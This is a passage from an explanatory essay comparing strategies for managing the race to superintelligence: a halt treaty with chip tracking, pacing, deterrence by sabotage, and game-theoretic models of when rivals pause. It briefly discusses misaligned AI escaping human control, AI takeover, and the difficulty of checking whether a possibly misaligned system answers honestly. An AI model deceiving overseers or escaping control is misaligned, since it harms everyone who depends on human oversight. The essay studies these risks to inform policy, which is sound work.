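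#### A US national project

This is roughly Aschenbrenner's plan for a government-led race to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for it to fail, more or less in the order in which they would occur:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. A rival attacks before the project is finished.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or better methods.
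5. The AI is misaligned and people lose control.
6. Superintelligence doesn't deliver military dominance.
7. Somebody uses it to seize power at home, or the government cannot bring itself to use it.

Some of these failures would be merely disappointing, but the plan works only if it avoids all seven. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all. A halt also needs several things to go right, so this calculation doesn't settle which is better. But failure of the plan would usually be worse than failure of a halt, because nobody can try again after losing control of a superintelligence. If a halt collapses, the world is probably back in a race, perhaps a worse one.

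Barnett and Scher see one advantage in a national project, because a government could shut down AI development more easily after centralizing it. But the government would first have to notice the danger, which would be hard in a rushed project. The people running the project would also have to give up the power they were about to gain.

#### Light touch

Under this approach, companies stay in charge, and the government does little more than help them with security. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper describes this as close to how things stood in April 2026. The approach alarms China less than a national project would, and it is easy because it requires the government to decide almost nothing. But competing companies cut corners on safety, foreign states steal their models, and sooner or later somebody releases a model that can help make a biological weapon.

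Supporters of continued AI development hope that an American company will get far enough ahead to force others into an agreement, that defensive technology will stay ahead of attackers, or that the United States and China will develop AI slowly while inspecting each other. Barnett and Scher object that AI keeps getting more capable in all of these scenarios, so each depends on alignment being fairly easy. They also doubt that the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would work, because society would need a working defence in every important field and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

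#### Threat of sabotage

On the last route, states hold back AI development by threatening to wreck each other's projects. These threats could lead to war, or fail if a project were too well hidden to attack. Even if they ended the contest for world domination, countries might still rush towards superintelligence for the money.

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt because they think solving alignment may take decades, and no other route gives researchers that long. If alignment needed only another year or two of work, a brief pause on one of the faster routes might be enough. Much of the policy disagreement among people who accept the risk is about how long alignment will take.

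### What an enforceable halt needs

In a later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the halt into a draft treaty, which others call "Plan S". The United States and China would lead it because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

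**Limits on training.** The treaty would measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be fatal.

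**Tracking chips.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Governments would trace new chips from the factory and search for old ones through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. Tracking only new chips would be easier but not enough, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. At full capacity, 16 H100s would take roughly two to four years to reach the banned level of training computation, but only a week or two to reach the level that requires approval. Small hidden clusters could therefore break the rules, but they couldn't train a leading model quickly.

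**Limits on research.** The proposal presents this as its least appealing part. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could do after four years what had taken about 80 times as many at the start. Sudden advances are worse because they come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress. Without limits on research, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including people's own. The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

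**Verification.** At first, inspectors would need to be where the chips are, because nobody has yet built a tamper-proof way to monitor chips remotely. Research is harder to check because it doesn't need a large building. Scher and colleagues assume that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills, so officials could interview them, and they could also report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. The United States and China could each gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to trust a shared agency.

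**A response to states that refuse.** Members would deny chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement, then turn to diplomacy and sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the effort, wording broad enough to include an attack. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be a grave step, and the earlier paper's low rating for war looks optimistic in that case.

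Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had dismissed a moratorium earlier in 2025. They argued that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification or a threat of force each side would suspect the other and keep developing them. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause but a weaker one to Plan S, which has both inspections and penalties. Their point about the armed forces still applies, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding the rest in stages.

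If governments wait until somebody has trained a model that can do most AI research by itself, they will have to control how people run that model as well as how people train new ones, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August 2026 suggests that this problem is no longer remote. The draft came out before that summer's rapid progress, so its limits may already need to be tighter.

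The restrictions would lift once alignment was a mature science with years of successes, protection against misuse was strong, and a monitored global project was in place to continue the work. The paper admits that until then people would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers. These losses and risks would have been unnecessary if superintelligence was safe all along.

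### Slowing down without stopping

A simpler proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The second condition would let the public refuse even a safe superintelligence, so the statement also appeals to people with worries other than extinction.

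The statement appears to ban less than Plan S, because companies could keep improving AI as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. But it is hard to know where to stop. Plan S sets its limit before AI can automate AI research, because superintelligence might follow within months. The statement is a demand rather than a treaty and sets no such limit, so people who signed it could disagree about whether next year's models should be legal.

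"Pacing" became the popular alternative in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI above a chosen level of ability gets built, in one country or worldwide. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares it to flattening the curve of an epidemic, with society speeding up AI development when it feels secure and slowing it when institutions are falling behind. Leicht considers a full pause a blunder because progress might resume later in worse circumstances, but he complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve.

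In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They wanted the option to slow down, much as Barnett and Scher want an off switch before a halt, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that people at the top of the industry increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk going first.

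In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can catch up, although progress would still seem fast. But in a November sequel he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

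Some people doubt that Amodei means it. Commenting on an earlier Anthropic proposal in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He also gave a slowdown "zero chance", if only because Elon Musk would never agree to one. That is a fair prediction about voluntary restraint, but a weaker argument against a law that would also bind Musk.

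One detailed proposal for such a law would let companies keep their chips but limit how they use them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check, and that regulators then cap the share used to make AI more capable. In its example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on that work, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. After reallocation, the shares are 19%, 51% and 11%. The company has more to sell, at least for a while, so it has less reason to fight the rule than if it had to switch its chips off.

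Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to arrange something more durable, such as Plan S or their own group's "Plan A".

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. Plan A is an international effort to pace AI development, within a wider package of policies. In the scenario, countries coordinate before any of them regulates its own companies heavily. Within weeks of publication, members of the project suggested that America might do better to regulate first and bring in other countries afterwards. They argued that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and would have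 less advanced technology to steal.

### How the size of the risk changes the choice

How much states should slow down depends on how dangerous the present route is. The risks at the top of this table represent the views of an optimist and a pessimist. The other figures are invented, based on the assumptions that pacing halves the risk of extinction and that a halt cuts it by nine-tenths but adds two percentage points of risk of some other disaster, such as a war over enforcement. For simplicity, that disaster is counted as being as bad as extinction.

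| Policy | Risk starts at 3% | Risk starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 3% | 60% |
| Pacing | 1.5% | 30% |
| Halt | 2.3% | 8% |

The optimist should prefer pacing, since the dangers of a halt outweigh the extra safety it brings. The pessimist should prefer a halt, because its dangers are minor compared with the 30% chance of extinction that would remain under pacing. Whether a state should threaten to attack a data centre also depends on the estimated risk. If the data centre has a 60% chance of killing everyone, running some risk of war to stop it could make sense. At 3%, that would be much harder to justify, and the case for staying ahead of a hostile rival regains most of its strength.

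The table overstates the benefit of pacing in the pessimist's column. People who put the risk above half usually do so because they think alignment is very hard and could take decades, in which case a one-year delay would remove very little of the risk. An optimist may think that a few months of careful testing would solve the remaining problems, and that a short delay might therefore remove nearly all of the risk. So a person's estimates of the danger and of how much pacing would help tend to support the same policy.

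People with similar estimates of the risk can want different policies because they disagree about what a slowdown would achieve. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, and they note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They also quote Amodei as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, a figure that covers more than extinction. Yet he opposes a pause, because he believes that people can make AI safe while continuing to build it and that stopping would give authoritarian states the lead.

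In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reads Amodei as suggesting that America could make the risk very small largely by slowing down at home. Lifland thinks that making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international deal.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to accept far less risk than either side is discussing. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the largest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. A 1% risk is more than 3,000 times that. But Compton's standard is easier to apply when stopping means giving up little. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that Germany had already been defeated, and nobody believed that a rival would ignite the atmosphere if the Americans held back.

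### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer a strategy that can start without a treaty. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

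Rivals could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or disrupt training runs. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten something unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the attackers would have the advantage. A missile can destroy any data centre above ground, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Saboteurs could also tamper with an underground data centre during construction.

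The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on everyone fearing extinction, because a state would also want to stop a rival that could control its superintelligence. This is an advantage over a halt, which requires leaders to believe in the danger. But it also means that states would sabotage bids for power rather than unsafe AI in general. If several countries were advancing side by side, they might not feel threatened enough to attack one another, even though all their systems were dangerous.

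Detection is the most basic difficulty, because a rival has to notice and disable the project before it can produce a decisive advantage. Today's huge data centres are easy to see, but projects could become harder to detect if developers spread training over many sites or needed fewer chips. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting foreign spies in. The victim would also learn from each successful attack how to prevent the next one.

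This puts MAIM at odds with the advice to secure AI labs, because tight security stops rival states from seeing what a lab is doing, and those states' threats are supposed to keep everyone safe. A state that can no longer see inside a lab may assume the worst and bomb it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gathers the arguments on both sides. He considers the case in which America leads and China does the sabotaging. One problem is that no single event clearly calls for an attack, as a nuclear launch would. America could add a few more chips each month, and no single month's addition would seem worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Nobody has told Russia exactly what its aircraft must do before NATO shoots one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO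 would never shoot.

He also worries about escalation. China might hesitate to strike American soil because the Americans could strike back, and the Americans might assume that China was bluffing. Starting with small cyberattacks would show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate. But AI data centres are important to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant as a warning could look like the start of a war.

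Delaney roughly estimates the probability of three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if America alone gets superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China carries out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that America backs down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. The delay might be much longer than six months, but for someone who thinks alignment needs decades, a one-in-four chance of a delay of uncertain length is a poor main plan.

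Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make the stalemate safer. States would agree in advance which kinds of project would provoke which kinds of attack, put data centres far from cities, and let each other's inspectors in. AI could eventually do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing the site's secrets. With these measures, MAIM looks a good deal like Plan S. Both depend on inspections and allow an attack as a last resort, but under MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

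### Leading in order to be safe

The same fear of extinction can lead to the opposite policy, in which the most careful state tries to get close to superintelligence first. If somebody is going to build it regardless, the world is safer with that state ahead, because it can stop and work on safety while its rivals are still behind. If it were level with them, stopping would leave the decision to someone less careful. Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, writing that America could partly "cash in" a lead for extra work on alignment.

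Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack before America finished, and that America could then either persuade China to accept its safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. They also object to his assumption that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has talked about dominance and shown little concern for alignment. A different administration might behave differently, so this last objection applies more to trusting a particular leader with the plan than to the plan itself.

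Their more lasting objection, which the earlier paper also made, is that if the United States races to build superintelligence, it could provoke China to race too. A race would also make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety and would encourage both to keep their research secret.

Suppose a rival will reach a dangerous level of AI in January 2030, and a careful state will get there in July 2029. If the careful state speeds up and arrives in January 2029 instead, its lead doubles to a year, which it can spend studying a nearly dangerous system. But the rival still arrives in January 2030, so the careful state has gained no extra time overall. If the rival responds by also speeding up six months, the lead shrinks back to six months and everyone has lost half a year.

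A lead gained by slowing the rival is more useful than one gained by building faster. Better security against theft or tighter controls on chips could push the rival's date back to 2031, giving everybody another year to work on safety. The argument that a state should lead in order to be safe therefore supports guarding laboratories more than speeding up their work, although a rival that fears being left behind may find either alarming.

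#### How long the lead would have to be

A state's lead over its rivals has to be long enough to make its own system safe and then to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. If it spends the whole lead on alignment, it will finish its safe superintelligence just as a rival reaches the dangerous level, with no time left to use it to protect anyone.

Rendall and colleagues don't estimate how long that would be. Aschenbrenner hoped for an American lead of about two years, but Scher and colleagues put the actual lead at about six months in late 2025. They also say that even a five-year pause might not be long enough to solve alignment, and Larsen and Dean think that one more year would probably not be enough. If either group is right, no lead America could plausibly get would be long enough. The argument works only if the remaining safety problems would take months rather than years to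 solve.

AI might make that possible. If thousands of copies of a capable system worked on alignment, they could do many years' worth of research in six months. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they wouldn't count on it. An early system may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and a cleverer one is more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would also need a way to tell whether a system that might be misaligned was answering honestly about how to align it.

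Lifland keeps a version of the lead argument as a last resort. He would have America pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He would turn to "Plan B" only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Under Plan B, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down. Aschenbrenner would instead have America get far ahead first and then offer China a deal. That order makes sense if China is certain to race anyway, but otherwise America would be starting a race that might have been avoided.

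## How does the risk change the incentives of rival states?

A government that wants everyone to stop building superintelligence has to consider whether its rival would gain by continuing. Aschenbrenner thinks a rival almost always would, so an agreement to stop would soon collapse. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests that he is right if the risk of extinction is small but may be wrong if it is large.

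### Two kinds of arms race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to explain the two games that matter most. Suppose building a bomb costs a country 1, and a country with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each loses 1 and takes nothing. Each cell gives country A's payoff, then country B's.

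| Building the bomb | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B doesn't build, A gets 1 by building and 0 by not building. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by not building. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both build and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises not to build do little to help, because each side would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs.

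The incentives for using the bombs are different. A surprise attack might destroy some of the enemy's missiles but leave enough for painful retaliation.

| Using the bomb | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A would rather refrain if B refrains, but would rather strike if B is about to strike, because −4 is better than −5. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Either both sides refrain or both strike. Both prefer peace and will keep it as long as each trusts the other to do so.

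Diplomats therefore have a harder job in a prisoner's dilemma, where they have to change the payoffs with rewards or penalties, than in a stag hunt, where they only have to convince each side that the other is holding back.

### The risk at which the game changes

The post argues that building superintelligence can be either game, depending on the risk. Let q be the chance that the first country to build it loses control, W the value of winning with a system under control, and D the negative payoff from doom, with size |D|. A country's payoff is −W if it loses to a rival's controlled system, and 0 if nobody builds one.

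Suppose that the rival pauses. A country that builds anyway expects (1 − q)W − q|D|, and a country that pauses gets 0. Pausing is better if q|D| is larger than (1 − q)W, which is the same as:

q > W / (W + |D|)

Below this switch point the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, a country wants to pause if its rival does, and the race is a stag hunt. If the rival is building, joining in pays at any risk short of certain doom, because the model makes doom equally likely either way and joining gives an even chance of winning. With W at 1 and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the payoffs are:

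| Outcome for a country | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, a country does better by building it alone than by joining its rivals in a pause. At 20%, the pause is better, and a country would keep to it even if nobody could detect cheating, because its own secret project would be too likely to kill its people.

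The level of risk at which the game changes depends only on how bad extinction is compared with how good winning is. If extinction is as bad as winning is good, the game changes at 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the game changes at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments whom the post quotes, wrote that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only if extinction is no worse than defeat. Some governments may believe this, but most people would rather live under a rival than die.

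The post's author considers nine a conservative ratio and 99 plausible. One reader objected that winning could be as good as doom is bad, or better, if the winner can use the resources of the whole universe. By contrast, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that winning everything is worth at most 1.5 times as much to a state as a cooperative outcome, because states care mostly about keeping what they have. If cooperation counts as 1, and defeat and doom both count as 0, a state facing a 10% risk of doom should break an agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Few states could be that confident, although one with a large secret lead might be.

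The post makes several other simplifying assumptions. Both countries share the same estimates and choose once, at the same moment. A country that builds alone is certain to succeed, and if both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The first superintelligence determines the outcome, so a second one can neither rescue people nor add to the danger. Racing doesn't make the winner's system less safe. The post shows that making the chances unequal or changing how bad it is to lose doesn't move the switch point, but some of the other assumptions matter a lot.

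### How much trust a pause needs

Above the switch point, a joint pause is possible if each country is confident enough that its rival will pause too. In the post's model, pausing is the better choice for a country if the chance that its rival pauses is higher than (1 − q)W / (q|D|), where q is the risk of doom, W is the value of winning and D is the value of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that puts the risk at 11% needs to be 90% sure that its rival will pause. At 15% it needs to be 63% sure, and at 20% only 44%. When the risk is just above the switch point, an agreement is therefore possible only between governments that trust each other almost completely.

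This partly rescues Ash's argument, whose main point was that losing is terrible because a country can't retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. The post correctly replies that how bad losing is doesn't affect the switch point, but it does affect how much trust a country needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required trust rises from 44% to 62%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. They conclude that an agreement could survive even if inspections were far from perfect.

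The figure is low because cooperation is assumed to be worth ten times as much as a race. The reason given is that a prize decisive enough to race for would also bring the dangers of war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home.

A government might race even if it is fully aware of the danger. Suppose America thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. Suppose it also considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival would build. But an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision, even though China might still cheat.

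### Pausing together and pausing alone

Formal models of an AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus precautions, builds the first AI. A disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer precautions.

One model of an AI race includes a case where skill matters about as much as precautions and nobody knows how skilled any team is. If two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, they each drop half of their precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, they take every precaution and the danger disappears. Hostility matters so much partly because, in the model, a disaster is never worse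 than defeat by a hated rival.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, so it is no surprise that they were looking for conditions that favour a moratorium. But their formulas are easy to check. Two states each choose to pause or race, and five quantities determine what they should do:

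- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** is measured against a safe win, which counts as 1. A safe loss counts as 1 − W.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** makes the result depend less on capability.
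- **The safety level (s)** is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ measure how much speed a state gains by racing. A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

A state whose rival is racing should pause anyway if:

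C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For equal rivals P is 0.5, and with σ at 0.1, B is 1.5. The thresholds are then:

| Equal rivals | A joint pause is stable from | Pausing alone pays from |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

In the top row, a joint pause holds once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good, but pausing while the rival races makes sense only once it is about 8.9 times as bad. The thresholds differ because pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe much less when the rival is racing. If the rival is pausing, a state that races raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% and the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12%. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses lowers its chance of winning by the same 32 points, from 50% to 18%, but the chance of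 catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the racing rival will probably win.

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, since the states have less to gain from winning. A larger σ also lowers them, because racing improves a state's chances less when luck plays a bigger part. The term σ is better understood as luck because, in the formulas, one of the two states always builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues instead describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

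The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, a catastrophe would do too little harm to deter either state, so both race. In Trust, it is stable for both states to race and also for both to pause, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. For equal rivals in the top row, Preemption lies below 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above 8.9.

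Subversion, the fourth world, arises only when the contest is unequal. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both sides made the same choice. It should then pause once C reaches about 1, whatever its rival does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing against a paused frontrunner, so it won't join the pause until C reaches 3.7. Between those two values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. A large American lead would therefore make America more willing to stop and China less willing, which is a problem for anyone who wants America to build such a lead and then stop.

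Countries also give up less by pausing in Roussel and colleagues' paper than in the LessWrong post. If both countries pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely in the paper, with an even chance for each, whereas nobody gets it in the post. At a 15% risk, a joint pause can hold in the paper if doom is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 5.7 times in the post. Governments should therefore find it easier to agree to a pause that leads to safe development than to an indefinite one, provided they believe safe development is possible.

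A leading state can't pause alone for long. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), where the follower starts six months behind, a leader that pauses alone to work on safety falls behind after about a year.

### Whether danger can stop a race that has started

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives the simplest version of the choice. It assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. Each can develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by neglecting safety. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

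If two countries race at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If one accelerates alone, the slower country's chance falls to x, so the faster country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of first place and B is the value of second. Accelerating also exposes the faster country to a danger whose harm to it is c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if c is larger, both can settle on the slower speed. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A harm of 1 won't restrain either country, but a harm of 4 can.

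Once one country accelerates, however, both incur c whatever the second does, so the second gains by accelerating too, even if c is enormous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) bases its theory on this point. It models a race already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and each side expects the other to continue. The catastrophe is equally bad for both, so it cancels out when each side compares waiting with deploying its system. Countries may then deploy systems that they expect to do more harm than good. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable accident would not stop the race.

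These two models disagree less than they seem to, because the RAND report considers whether countries will start a race and Tan considers whether they will stop one. Together, they suggest that fear of extinction is much more useful before each side has concluded that the other is racing.

Tan's cancellation depends on the danger being the same whether one country builds or both do. If each project could cause extinction by itself, joining the race would add to the danger. In the earlier example of two independent projects, the second raised the total risk from 10% to 19%. With those figures, staying out is the better choice in the post's model if doom is more than ten times as bad as winning is good. The post's author acknowledges in a comment that pausing could become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk if a loser's AI could also cause doom. The incentive to stay out therefore depends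 largely on whether the first superintelligence would prevent others from appearing.

Tan's proposed remedies include sharing the prize, and the RAND formula shows why that could help. If the winner's promises raise the value of second place from 2 to 7, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 2.4 to 0.9, so a loss of 1 from the danger is enough to make restraint stable. The loser would have to believe those promises, however, and Aschenbrenner's offer to China faces the same problem.

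### Restraint over time

Governments can change course as they watch each other. Abraham and colleagues model this by letting countries choose a speed in each of many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose that accelerating would bring a country a net gain of 1.4 if AGI arrived this round, but that restraint earns 0.3 more in each round without AGI. A country that commits to one speed should then choose restraint if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 18%, and accelerate if it is higher.

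On these assumptions, governments would find it easier to agree early than late. But this holds only if restraint is more profitable in the meantime, and a company that releases better models sooner may well earn more. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) finds that repeated play makes matters worse. In Root's basic game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and cooperation becomes possible only after he adds existential and other systemic risks that build up over time.

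*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of timing. In its model, two companies can speed up or slow down AI development at any moment, while safety research advances steadily. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when the leading company is ahead of safety research. The companies can race at full speed or move only as fast as safety research does.

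What they do depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which racing would bring on a disaster:

- **Low hazard.** Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Both companies would rather race together than pace together, so neither wants rescuing from the race.
- **Middle hazard.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Between these cutoffs both companies prefer pacing, but they can get stuck in a race.
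- **High hazard.** Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety research moves at half of top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine-tenths. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

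With a constant hazard, companies that had to choose one speed forever would be in a prisoner's dilemma throughout the middle region. But companies can see and respond to each other's moves, so one that speeds up has to expect its rival to do the same, and that threat can keep both at a safe pace.

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit, but they think their results might also apply to competition between America and China. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players also cared about the wider harm from a disaster. A government presumably would, but it might also fear conquest, which the companies in the model don't have to worry about.

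### What rivals can see of each other

The threat of a response deters a company from speeding up only if its rivals notice in time. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that hide new models until deployment, which lets them speed up secretly and build a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals notice is below a limit, which shrinks as the hazard falls. With safety research at half of top speed and the paper's example values for profits and patience, a constant hazard of 0.9 allows a delay about seven times as long as a hazard of 0.6. So governments that think the danger is moderate need better inspections than governments that think it is severe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on models before release.

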